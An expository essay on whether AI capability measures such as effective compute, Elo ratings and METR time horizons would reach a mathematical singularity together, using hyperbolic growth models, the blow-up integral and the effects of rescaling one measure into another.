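# Whether AI Capability Measures Go to Infinity Together: Testing Hyperbolic Growth and Singularity Models

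## What it means for a measure of AI capability to go to infinity

Hyperbolic growth speeds up so sharply that its formula reaches infinity on a definite date. A much-cited example comes from demography. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster of the University of Illinois and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They fitted a curve in which population is almost inversely proportional to the number of years left until a final date, and estimated that date from the data. The best fit was 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The title of their article in *Science* gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026.

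Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the human race would breed itself to infinity. The predicted date, 13 November 2026, was his birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). That date has passed, as UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) records, and the world has about 8.3 billion people.

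The curve took a long time to fail, though. It was more accurate than the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby titled a letter to *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell behind the curve around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), although Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has it still ahead in 1994. The fitted formula gives more than 60 billion people for 2024, but the population that year was 8.2 billion, according to UN DESA's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024).

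The population growth rate peaked at over 2% a year in 1963 (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*), some thirty years before the population fell below the fitted curve, and it was below 1% by 2020. The curve's growth rate is roughly one divided by the years remaining until it reaches infinity, which is about 1.6% in 1963 and nearly 3% in 1993. In 1963 the real population was therefore growing faster than the curve, and its lead took decades to disappear. The forecast still looked successful by population size alone long after the growth rate had stopped rising.

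That basis was a feedback loop. The three authors argued that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population solves its problems better and grows faster per head. Demographers interviewed for Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) instead attributed the boom mostly to falling death rates, above all among children. That source of growth runs out because death rates can fall only so far, and parents who expect their children to live usually choose smaller families.

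Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that hyperbolic growth has since returned as a hypothesis about software. AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. If each improvement speeds up the next one strongly enough, AI progress could follow the kind of curve that von Foerster and his students drew for population. The mathematician I. J. Good called such a process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. How strong the effect must be can be worked out from a differential equation.

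### The growth law and its date

Let A be some measure of what AI systems can do, and suppose that its rate of change depends on its present level:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and the exponent p describes how strongly the current level of A feeds back into its growth. (Some papers write r for p.) With p = 0, there is no feedback and A rises in a straight line. With p between 0 and 1, A grows faster than a straight line but slower than any exponential. For example, when p = 1/2, A grows with the square of time. With p = 1, growth is exponential, so A gains the same percentage every year and its doubling time stays constant.

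Above 1 the behaviour is different in kind. Doubling A now more than doubles its speed, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, always by the same factor. Doubling times that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total, in the way that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. The equation therefore fits infinitely many doublings into a finite stretch of time. Starting from a level A0 at time zero, A passes every finite level before the date

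t* = A0^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

Such a date is a *singularity* of the model, which means only that the curve has a vertical asymptote there.

With p = 2, k = 1 and A0 = 1, the formula gives t* = 1, and the solution is A = 1/(1 − t). A is 2 when t = 0.5, 4 when t = 0.75, 8 when t = 0.875 and 1,000 when t = 0.999. At t = 1 the denominator is zero. An exponential that starts at the same level and speed reaches only about 2.7 by t = 1. The population fit of 1960 corresponds to p = 2.01, close to the value used here.

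The date can be written more simply as t* = 1/((p − 1)g), where g is the proportional growth rate at the start, so it depends only on g and how far p exceeds 1. Li and colleagues work through an example for AI software, using p = 1.39, from the central estimates in earlier work by Chan and colleagues, and a starting growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. This puts the date 16.65 months away. They offer the number as an illustration, not a forecast, because it is sensitive to p. With the same starting growth rate, the wait is about 65 months at p = 1.1, and there is no finite date at p = 1.

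### Faster than exponential, without a date

In this family of equations, everything that grows faster than an exponential has a singularity, but this is not true of growth equations in general. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) drops the assumption that growth follows a power of A and studies the more general law dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive from the starting level upwards.

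The derivation is short. When A is climbing at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these small times from A0 to some higher level gives the time needed to reach that level. Adding them up all the way gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to infinity

If the integral is finite, A passes every level by a finite date; otherwise A never has a vertical asymptote, however fast it grows. Ord calls the finiteness of this integral the blow-up condition. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral is finite exactly when p is greater than 1, and the formula for t* above gives its value.

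Super-exponential growth asks for less. It means growth that eventually overtakes every exponential, and for that it is enough that f(A)/A, the proportional growth rate, rises without limit as A does. The standard example of the gap between the two conditions is

dA/dt = A log A

with A starting above 1 and log the natural logarithm. The growth rate is log A, which has no upper limit, so the growth is super-exponential. To solve the equation, look at log A instead of A: it obeys the plain exponential law, so A is the exponential of an exponential. The integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which does go to infinity, but so slowly that a person could be forgiven for thinking it had stopped. Starting from A = e (about 2.7), A passes 10^100 after only 5.4 units of time. It is still finite then, and at every later time.

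If the A log A path and a path with the weak power law dA/dt = A^1.1 both start at A = e with k = 1, then by t = 5 the first has reached about 10^64 and the second about 8,500. Yet only the second has a singularity, at t = 9.05. How fast a model grows over any observable range therefore doesn't determine whether it has a singularity. The blow-up condition depends on f at every level of A up to infinity, and faster growth at some levels can make up for slower growth at others.

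| Growth law dA/dt | How A grows with time | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | straight line | no |
| √A | square of time | no |
| A | exponential | no |
| A log A | exponential of an exponential | no |
| A (log A)² | exponential of 1/(t* − t) | yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | yes |

The growth laws A (log A)² and e^A produce singularities, but their curves are not hyperbolas. Near the singularity, the first curve rises faster than any hyperbola, while the second rises more slowly than any hyperbola but still reaches infinity in finite time. Ord uses *singular growth* for every path with a singularity and *hyperbolic* only for those that follow a power law.

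If p could be any number, the A log A case would seem unlikely, because growth that is super-exponential but not singular sits between p = 1 and every p above 1. Ord concedes that this zone is narrow, and that duplicated effort or ideas that get harder to find could easily push growth out of it. But he describes one way growth could fall within it. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from one another, then total progress is proportional to A log A. Ray Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with the word "singularity", preferred this form for much the same reason, and because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

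Rising growth rates alone therefore do not imply that a measure will reach infinity by some date. A measure that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on would be super-exponential but would have no singularity.

### Reading the date as a breakdown

Ord is not sure that anyone who works with these models believes the modelled quantity will become infinite. The usual interpretation of t* comes from physics, where a singularity marks a place where the model must have stopped being true, so something the equation leaves out has to take over before t*. Li and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues interpret "infinite progress in finite time" in their own model the same way. If the calculated date were March 2028, the equation would have to fail by then, but it could fail a day or a year earlier.

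Growth could run into limits of chips, algorithms, training data, or perhaps intelligence itself. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, argues that frictions in finite systems typically slow growth long before the singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. It adds that no one knows where those frictions would begin for AI that automates AI research.

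A hyperbola can still be a useful description, just as biologists use exponentials for the early growth of a colony even though those eventually fail too. A small change to the worked example shows how much growth a hyperbola can describe before it fails. Replacing dA/dt = A² with dA/dt = A² − A³/1,000,000 caps A at one million. The correction slows growth by 0.1 percent at A = 1,000 and by 1 percent at A = 10,000, so the hyperbola gives nearly the right growth rate over four of the six orders of magnitude between the start and the ceiling. Over the same period, the matching exponential reaches only about 2.7. The hyperbola goes badly wrong only in a very short interval just before t*, but the last hundredfold gain happens in that interval.

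This is a fair defence of the hyperbola, but it holds only if the ceiling is far away, and a good fit to past data does not show how far away it is. The population curve fit two thousand years of estimates with a typical error of about 7%, yet the growth rate peaked three years after publication. In an essay reported by Nautilus, the economist Javier Birchenall imagines an observer in 200 BCE who, extrapolating from Neolithic trends, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Anyone who fits a hyperbola to AI progress has the same problem, usually with years of data where von Foerster had millennia.

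### What A might stand for

So far A has been "some measure of capability", and the equations can be written for any such measure. Many measures could serve as A for AI, and five matter most in what follows.

A **benchmark percentage** is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system solves. It cannot exceed 100.

An **Elo rating** scores players of chess, Go or any other contest by their results against one another. Each player is assigned a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Elo is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. It has no maximum. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially.

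The **time horizon** comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. A time horizon could in principle be any length, but METR's tasks run only to about 16 hours of human work, and METR does not consider its current suite able to measure longer horizons.

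The **Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)**, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Unlike those results, which are percentages, the index has no maximum.

**Effective compute** is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If new algorithms do the same job with a third of the computation, effective compute triples even if the hardware stays the same. Genewein and colleagues estimate yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from larger investment and 3 times from better algorithms. The product, rounded down, is about tenfold a year. Growth at a steady tenfold a year is exponential, so it has no singularity.

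Several recent models of AI research let A stand for computational efficiency, the software part of effective compute, because efficiency is much easier to define than intelligence. Ord observes that efficiency, or the amount of AI labour, explodes in such a model, which is different from modelling intelligence itself. The difference matters because people who want to know what AI systems will be able to do tend to look at benchmarks, ratings and time horizons. They can use a predicted date for infinite efficiency to learn about those measures only if infinity in one measure implies infinity in another. Ord calls two measures "similar" if this implication holds in both directions.

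## How to tell whether two measures must go to infinity together

Ord's definition of similar measures is conditional, so both measures may stop at some finite level. But if effective compute and some index of capability were similar, proving that one had a singularity, or that it had none, would prove the same of the other.

### A fixed formula between the measures

The clearest case is when a fixed formula turns one measure into the other, so that B = φ(A), where φ always increases and has no upper limit. Suppose A passes every finite level before t*. Because φ has no upper limit, for any target for B, say one million, there is a level of A at which B is at least that high. A passes that level before t*, so B passes the target before t* too. Conversely, if A stayed below some finite level, B would stay below the value of φ at that level, so B cannot go to infinity unless A does.

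The blow-up integral gives the same answer and shows that the two dates agree exactly. If dA/dt = f(A), the chain rule gives the speed of B:

dB/dt = φ′(A) f(A)

Here φ′ is the slope of φ, which is assumed to be positive. Each value of B corresponds to one value of A, so this speed depends only on B, and we can write it as g(B). The date of B's singularity is then the integral of dB/g(B) from the starting level B0 to infinity. Now change the variable from B to A. A small step dB equals φ′(A) dA, and so

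dB/g(B) = φ′(A) dA / (φ′(A) f(A)) = dA/f(A)

The slope cancels, the lower limit B0 becomes A0, and the upper limit is still infinity because φ has no upper bound. Both integrals therefore equal t*. Stretching the scale at some level makes B grow faster there, but it also increases the distance B must cover by the same factor.

For an example, take dA/dt = A² again, starting from A = 1, with the solution A = 1/(1 − t). Measure the same progress by B = ln A. The slope of the logarithm is 1/A, so

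dB/dt = A²/A = A = e^B

B starts at 0, and the integral of e^(−B) from 0 to infinity is 1. The solution is B = −ln(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1, when A does.

B stays small until just before the singularity. At t = 0.999, when A has reached 1,000, B is only 6.9. If the unit of time is a year, B passes 10 with 24 minutes left and 100 about 10^−36 seconds before the end. No research process could make progress in steps that short. Mathematically, the two measures share a singularity, but a model that broke down a day before t* would leave A at about 365 and B at only about 5.9.

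### What a change of scale preserves

Any change of scale of this kind preserves the existence and date of a singularity, but not most other descriptions of growth, including the exponent p.

Suppose that A follows the power law dA/dt = kA^p, and let B = A^q for some positive q. B then follows a power law too, but with the exponent

1 + (p − 1)/q

The new exponent is above 1 exactly when the old one is. Its distance from 1 is multiplied by 1/q and the proportional growth rate g by q, so the two changes cancel in the formula t* = 1/((p − 1)g). In the illustration by Li and colleagues, squaring the measure would lower the exponent from 1.39 to 1.195 and the doubling time from 4.5 months to 2.25, but t* would still be 16.65 months. An estimate of p therefore means little without the measure's scale, and comparing p between two measures is even less informative.

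Super-exponential growth does not survive either, as Ord points out in a footnote. The measure in the earlier example, with monthly growth of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, rises roughly as e^(0.05t²). Its logarithm rises as 0.05t², which is slower than any exponential. Taking logarithms repeatedly shows how differently a singularity behaves:

| Progress measured by A | The same progress measured by ln A | Measured by ln(ln A) | Singularity |
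|---|---|---|---|
| e^t | t | ln t | none on any scale |
| e^(e^t) | e^t | t | none on any scale |
| 1/(1 − t) | −ln(1 − t) | ln(−ln(1 − t)) | t = 1 on every scale |

Two logarithms turn the exponential of an exponential into a straight line. No number of logarithms removes the singularity in the last row.

A change of scale can also hide the warning signs. In the example above, the percentage growth rate of B = ln A falls until t = 0.63, nearly two thirds of the way to the singularity, and then rises. This is partly because B starts from zero, where any gain is a large percentage. If B is instead defined as 1 + ln A, which only moves the zero point, its percentage growth rate rises all the way.

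Elo ratings, being logarithms of playing strength, show what this means for someone with real data. If strength followed 1/(1 − t), a player would become ten times stronger, and so gain 400 points, by t = 0.9, another 400 by t = 0.99 and another 400 by t = 0.999. The rating would go to infinity at t = 1 along with the strength. (If some limit on play capped strength, it would cap the rating too.)

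To look for such growth in a table of ratings, one would examine how the speed of improvement depends on the rating already reached. With p = 2, each further 400 points makes improvement ten times faster. With p = 1.1, each 400 points makes it only about 26% faster, but strength and rating would both still have a singularity. A program that gains a steady 50 points a year multiplies its strength by about 1.33 each year and has no singularity on either scale. Even a rating that grew exponentially would not have one, since strength would then follow the middle row of the table. So an upward curve in a plot of ratings indicates a singularity only if the rating's speed increases fast enough with the rating to satisfy the blow-up condition.

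### Linked growth rates

Few pairs of AI measures are related by a known formula like the one for Elo. More often, the evidence is the percentage by which each measure grew over the same period. The test below for such cases follows from the definition of similar measures and does not come from Ord or the other works discussed here.

Suppose that B grows by c(A) percent for each percent that A grows, where c may change as A rises but is never negative. In terms of logarithms,

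d(ln B) = c(A) d(ln A)

Adding up these small steps from the starting levels gives

ln B − ln B0 = ∫ c(A) d(ln A), taken from ln A0 to ln A

B goes to infinity exactly when its logarithm does. So as A goes to infinity, B does too if the integral of c(A) with respect to ln A is infinite, and B levels off if the integral is finite. B cannot reach infinity before A as long as c is finite at every finite level of A, because the integral up to that level is then finite as well. Under that condition, an infinite integral makes the two measures similar, and they go to infinity on the same date.

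Any constant c above zero passes the test, however small. If B grows by only 0.01% for each 1% growth in A, then B is proportional to A^0.01, and A must grow by a factor of about 10^30 for B to double. If A has a singularity, B still has one on the same date.

When c shrinks as A rises, the answer depends on how fast it shrinks. Let A start at e and B at 1:

| Percent growth of B per percent of A | B as a function of A | Does B go to infinity with A? |
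|---|---|---|
| constant c | proportional to A^c | yes |
| 1/ln A | ln A | yes |
| 1/(ln A)² | e^(1 − 1/ln A) | no, B never exceeds 2.72 |

B can therefore go to infinity even when its link to A keeps weakening, as in the second row, where c falls towards zero. After A has grown a millionfold, B is 14.8 in the second row and 2.5 in the third, where it has almost reached its limit.

The test works only if B has a meaningful zero, because percentages depend on where zero is. A 5% rise in an Elo rating, for instance, isn't a meaningful measure of improvement in play, so for ratings one has to use the formula directly. A more serious restriction is that the integral runs over every level of A up to infinity, while data cover only the levels that AI systems have reached so far. If the link has held steady over a thousandfold rise in A, that is some reason to expect it to hold over the next tenfold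 rise. Showing that the integral is infinite also requires an argument for why the link should persist.

### If intelligence is the logarithm of computing power

In the philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions with too little support. His reasons include physical constraints and ideas becoming harder to find. Another reason concerns this kind of link between measures. Processing speed, memory and similar capacities have grown exponentially, but he thinks intelligence grows less than proportionally with them.

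Thorstad's evidence comes largely from a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. Thorstad also argues from the number of transistors in the best circuits, which grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to that number, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. On a scale that adds one point for each doubling in transistors, the gain over the same period would be about 25 points.

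He concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would take super-exponential growth in the underlying capacities. Of hyperbolic growth in intelligence he writes: "Don't ask."

A logarithmic link between computing power and intelligence changes the shape of the curve completely, but it does not rule out an intelligence singularity. Suppose, as he does, that intelligence B is the logarithm of computing power A. If A follows the hyperbola 1/(1 − t), then B = −ln(1 − t), and both go to infinity at t = 1. He is right about exponential growth, since B = e^t requires A = e^(e^t). He is also right that B can follow a hyperbola only if A rises faster than any hyperbola, as the exponential of 1/(1 − t), but B does not have to follow a hyperbola to reach a singularity.

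However, the shape matters for the claim Thorstad disputes. The singularity hypothesis, as he states it, requires intelligence to become very large but not infinite. Loosemore and Goertzel, two defenders he quotes, set the minimum at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. If the human level is 1 on the natural-logarithm scale, reaching 100 requires computing power to grow by a factor of about 10^43. Any model of computing would have broken down long before that. So the objection fails against the claim that both measures go to infinity on the same date, but it is strong against the claim that intelligence would be enormous by the time growth stopped.

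In Nick Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, which Thorstad uses as an example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. The natural logarithm of intelligence rises by only 0.69 in the first 7.5 months and by 6.9 in the first 17.9, but it also reaches infinity at 18 months.

Linear gains in Elo are exponential gains in playing strength, so the evidence from games is weaker than it looks. Thorstad invites defenders of the hypothesis to supply measures that show consistent exponential increase, and says that no plausible ones have appeared. Playing strength, in the results he cites, is one such measure. METR's time horizon, published in 2025 after his article, has also risen exponentially.

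This reply is a little too easy, because someone who is free to choose the scale can always meet the challenge. If any measure B rises linearly, e^B rises exponentially. But Thorstad also asks defenders to explain why intelligence, on their chosen scale, should do what their argument needs, such as bringing proportional gains in the ability to design better AI. Rescaling cannot meet this second demand, which concerns the growth law f and calls for evidence about research, whatever units one uses.

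### Rescalings that only stretch and shift

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, allow a much narrower set of rescalings. They treat a capability measure I as interchangeable only with aI + b, where a is positive. This allows changes like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not taking a logarithm. Under their test, growth has no singularity if the Osgood integral, which has the same form as Ord's integral, is infinite.

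They count two kinds of event as a singularity. In the first, I goes to infinity by a finite date. As already argued, this criterion still holds after any rescaling that increases without limit, so it applies to many more measures than their framework admits. In the second, I approaches a finite level while its slope goes to infinity. This criterion still holds after stretching or shifting, since multiplying an infinite slope by a constant leaves it infinite, but not after a curved rescaling.

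Take I = 1 − √(1 − t). It starts at 0 and reaches 1 at t = 1. Its slope is 1/(2√(1 − t)), which goes to infinity at that moment, so the criterion counts t = 1 as a singularity. Now measure the same progress by

J = 1 − (1 − I)²

J increases with I from 0 to 1, so both measures rank systems in the same order. Substituting the formula for I gives J = t, a straight line with a slope of 1. The singularity has disappeared, although the AI systems haven't changed. Converting J back to I would turn the straight line into a curve with an infinite slope again. Unless there is a reason to prefer one scale, an infinite slope at a finite level is a result of the scale chosen.

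Jafari and colleagues define a standard capability scale from benchmark losses, where a lower loss means fewer errors. For each task, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the current loss to an irreducible minimum. They then take a weighted average across tasks and reverse its sign, so that capability rises as losses fall. Because a loss cannot fall below a true minimum, the average logarithm cannot fall below zero. Capability on this scale therefore cannot rise above zero, so it can never go to infinity. That leaves only the infinite-slope criterion, which depends on the choice of scale.

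They also propose estimating the feedback exponent from logged data, as the percentage by which the speed of I rises for each 1% rise in I, and they state that replacing I with aI + b leaves it unchanged. This is true of multiplying by a but not of adding b. If dI/dt = I², the exponent is 2 at every level. For I + 1, the exponent is 4 when I = 1 and approaches 2 only as I becomes large. A curved rescaling can even move the exponent across the threshold of 1. For B = ln A in the earlier example, the exponent at any moment equals B itself, so it is below 1 until t = 0.63, although the singularity at t = 1 is certain. They rule out a singularity when the exponent stays at or below 1 for *all* large I, and this condition is sound. But the choice of scale could easily mislead an operator who inferred safety from the exponent measured so far.

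### Capacities that track one another

The argument can work with a looser relation than a fixed formula. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose 2010 defence of the singularity hypothesis is one of Thorstad's main targets, described such a relation between two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of G can create successors with proportionately more of it. H is some other capacity that people care about, such as a kind of scientific reasoning. Chalmers asked when an explosion in G would lead to one in H.

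Chalmers requires G to "loosely track" H. Formally, this means that for every level y of H, there is some level x of G such that all systems with G above x have H above y. He also puts it in words, requiring only that a large enough increase in G can always produce some small increase in H. The verbal version is weaker if the small increases may keep shrinking. For example, if H = 1 − 1/G, a larger G always brings a larger H, but H never reaches 1. Chalmers therefore needs the formal version to conclude that H reaches arbitrarily high levels.

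Loose tracking works in only one direction. If G and H loosely track each other, neither can grow without bound while the other stays finite, which is Ord's similarity. This doesn't require an exact formula relating them. Suppose that systems with the same G differ widely in H, but that H always lies between half of ln G and twice ln G. The lower bound goes to infinity with G, so H must too, and the upper bound keeps H finite while G is finite. The two measures therefore diverge on the same date despite the scatter. This form of the condition is more useful for real measures, which never fit a curve exactly, and the test is whether the lowest H at a given G rises without limit as G grows.

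The relation also needs to hold only for the kinds of system that people build as AI progresses, so a counterexample from a design that nobody will build doesn't count against it. Chalmers requires the relation only within some type of system, such as a family of architectures.

The self-amplification premise is more fragile because it is a claim about proportions. Chalmers concedes that for any intelligence measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithm, on which it fails. For example, if each generation multiplies G by 1.1, it adds only a constant to ln G. Loose tracking doesn't have this weakness because it is about passing levels rather than ratios.

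There is little evidence that the capacity that amplifies itself and the capacity we care about increase together. To support the claim that gains are proportional, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average human, arguing that a relatively small difference in design ability determined whether someone designed a computer or nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, before the easy discoveries had run out, and that it conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. The second objection matters more here because, if it is right, the two capacities don't track each other even among people.

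### Diverging by the same date

Chalmers's argument counts generations but doesn't specify how long each one lasts. He imagines that a hundredfold rise in H might take a thousandfold rise in G. If G rises 10% per generation, that takes 73 generations. If each generation lasts a year, G grows exponentially. G and H both eventually pass every level, but G has no singularity because it is finite at every date.

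Read literally, Ord's definition requires only growth without bound. But he uses it to conclude that either both measures satisfy the blow-up condition or neither does, which requires both to diverge by the same date. A fixed formula guarantees this, unlike correlation over time, because it connects the values of A and B at each moment.

A delay between two measures is enough to make them go to infinity at different times. Let A = 1/(1 − t) be the capability of the systems inside a company, and let B be the capability of the systems it has released, always 0.1 units of time behind. Then B = 1/(1.1 − t). At t = 1, when A goes to infinity, B is only 10. B would go to infinity at t = 1.1, but the model has already broken down by then. Six evenly spaced readings between t = 0 and t = 0.5 would not show this, since the correlation between the logarithms of A and B over those readings is 0.9999.

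Chalmers's argument allows a gap of this kind. He notes that G need only track the ability to *create* systems with a high H, not H itself. Creating those systems takes time. If this delay shrinks to zero quickly enough as G rises, the two dates can still coincide, but a fixed delay always separates them.

A good fit between two measures does not settle the question either. In the example of the delay, one can eliminate t and write B exactly as a function of A:

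B = A/(1 + 0.1A)

B is close to A when A is small and approaches 10 when A is large. This formula is exact for this one history, but faster progress or a longer delay would have produced a different one. The formula relating Elo to playing strength, by contrast, comes from the definition of the rating, so it holds for every player, whatever path progress takes.

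## Measures that reach a limit while another goes to infinity

If the formula B = φ(A) that links two measures levels off, A can go to infinity while B rises only to a finite limit. Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, one that appears in A but not in B, although both measure the same progress. The term comes from black-hole physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 solution has a singularity at the event horizon, which physicists showed decades later to be an artefact of the coordinates.

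Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose it rises from 100 hours to 1,000, then to 10,000, and goes to infinity at t*. At t*, the system simply stops making mistakes. Its percentage of correct answers climbs to 100% and stays there. Many real systems never reach 100%, but there is nothing paradoxical about that score.

### From failure rates to time horizons

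METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way under a simple model of failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, where task length is the time a human would need. To complete a long task, the agent must complete every part of it. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, and the same chance on Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of completing both. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success, and the result is the same whether an hour's work is treated as one piece or as six pieces of ten minutes.

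The success rate therefore decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon H is the agent's half-life. The chance of completing a task of length T is 2^(−T/H), or 2^(−1/H) for a one-hour task with H in hours.

| Time horizon H | Success on a one-hour task | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | about 1 in a trillion |
| 10 hours | 93.3% | 6.3% |
| 100 hours | 99.3% | 75.8% |
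| 1,000 hours | 99.93% | 97.3% |
| infinite | 100% | 100% |

On the one-hour task, an infinite horizon is only 0.7 percentage points better than a horizon of 100 hours.

If H follows a hyperbola, K/(t* − t), then the failure rate per hour, ln 2/H, equals (ln 2/K)(t* − t). The same progress that sends H to infinity at t* therefore lowers the failure rate in a straight line to zero. If H is 10 hours when ten months remain, it is 20 hours with five months left and 100 hours with one month left. The failure rate goes from 6.9% an hour to 3.5% and then 0.7%, falling by the same 0.69 percentage points every month.

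If H instead grew exponentially, the failure rate would fall by a constant percentage each month and never reach zero. So in this model, a singularity in the time horizon requires removing every source of error. If ambiguous instructions or faulty scoring still caused one failure per thousand hours of work, H could not exceed 693 hours, even if the agent made no other errors.

### How well a constant failure rate fits

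METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) and fit success rates with a log-logistic curve, which has two free parameters and looks S-shaped when task length is on a logarithmic scale. Ord drew exponential curves, which have only one parameter, over METR's plots for six agents and judged that they fit roughly as well, though he did not run a formal comparison.

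An earlier result suggested that the exponential might be too simple. Kwa and colleagues found the 80% horizon to be 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, while a constant failure rate would make it only about 3.1 times shorter.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after seeing a new analysis that used the Weibull curve, 2^(−(T/H)^k). When k = 1, this is the exponential curve. When k is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as a task goes on. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for humans was about 0.37.

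The difference matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies 50 seconds. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

The value of k can be below 1 even if an agent doesn't become more dependable as it works through a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have a half-life of 10 hours, with a constant failure rate in each. The average success rate is 28% lower for one-hour tasks than for tasks of negligible length, but only 7% lower for eleven-hour tasks than for ten-hour tasks. By ten hours, nearly all successes come from tasks with the longer half-life, so the average failure rate drops even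 though no individual rate has changed. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no log-logistic or Weibull success curve, however well measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

Repeated runs can help show whether a model's failure rate changes during a task, even when the data mix different kinds of tasks. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. In the example, both probabilities are 56%, and they would match for any other mixture of tasks too. If failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, doubling the length should lower the probability of success more than requiring a second success does. Zhao makes this comparison on METR's public data and finds no model with clear evidence of a falling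 rate. For all five frontier models in the older of two data releases, the results point to a rising rate.

That second finding is fragile. In the newer release, a stricter version of the test, which pairs runs from different batches, is possible for five frontier models, and the finding holds for three of them. When Zhao keeps only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times, it holds for none of ten models. The test also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. METR's data can't confirm this because no task appears at two lengths. Longer tasks may be harder for AI than their human times suggest.

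The exponential does fairly well on a separate set of problems. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) used 50 problems from a website that combines mathematics with programming, and measured problem length by the times of the five fastest human solvers. For each AI system, they sorted the problems into six groups by human time and fitted an exponential to the groups' average success rates. The median R², the share of variation that the fit explains, was 0.92 across 22 systems. R² was 0.994 for GPT-5.4 but only 0.472 for GPT-5.1, and they have no clear explanation for the difference.

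There are only six averaged points, and Holmes and Schmitt had to drop groups in which a system solved nothing, since zero has no logarithm. They also point out that a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one mathematical idea, so it isn't much like a long chain of steps. The constant rate reasonably approximates success rates in the middle of the range, but it is a poor basis for claims about 99% reliability.

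These doubts about the curve don't remove the coordinate singularity. In the exponential, Weibull and log-logistic models, success depends on the ratio T/H and approaches 100% as that ratio goes to zero, provided that the shape of the curve stays fixed. The choice of curve does affect how success approaches 100% near t*. With k = 0.6 and a hyperbolic H, the chance of failing a one-hour task shrinks roughly as (t* − t)^0.6, which becomes infinitely steep at t*. Under the infinite-slope criterion of Jafari and colleagues, this would count as a singularity in the success rate, even though the success rate only reaches 100%.

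### A bounded index that follows a hyperbola

An index with a maximum can also look exactly like a measure on its way to infinity. Take the familiar path A = 1/(1 − t), and suppose that an analyst sees only the index

C = A/(1 + A)

C rises whenever A does but can never exceed 1. Substituting the formula for A gives C = 1/(2 − t), and differentiating gives

dC/dt = 1/(2 − t)² = C²

This is the hyperbolic growth law with p = 2. Every reading of C before t = 1 lies exactly on the hyperbola, so the analyst will fit it perfectly and extrapolate to infinity at t = 2.

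| t | A | C | C according to the extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | – | cannot exceed 1 | 2 |
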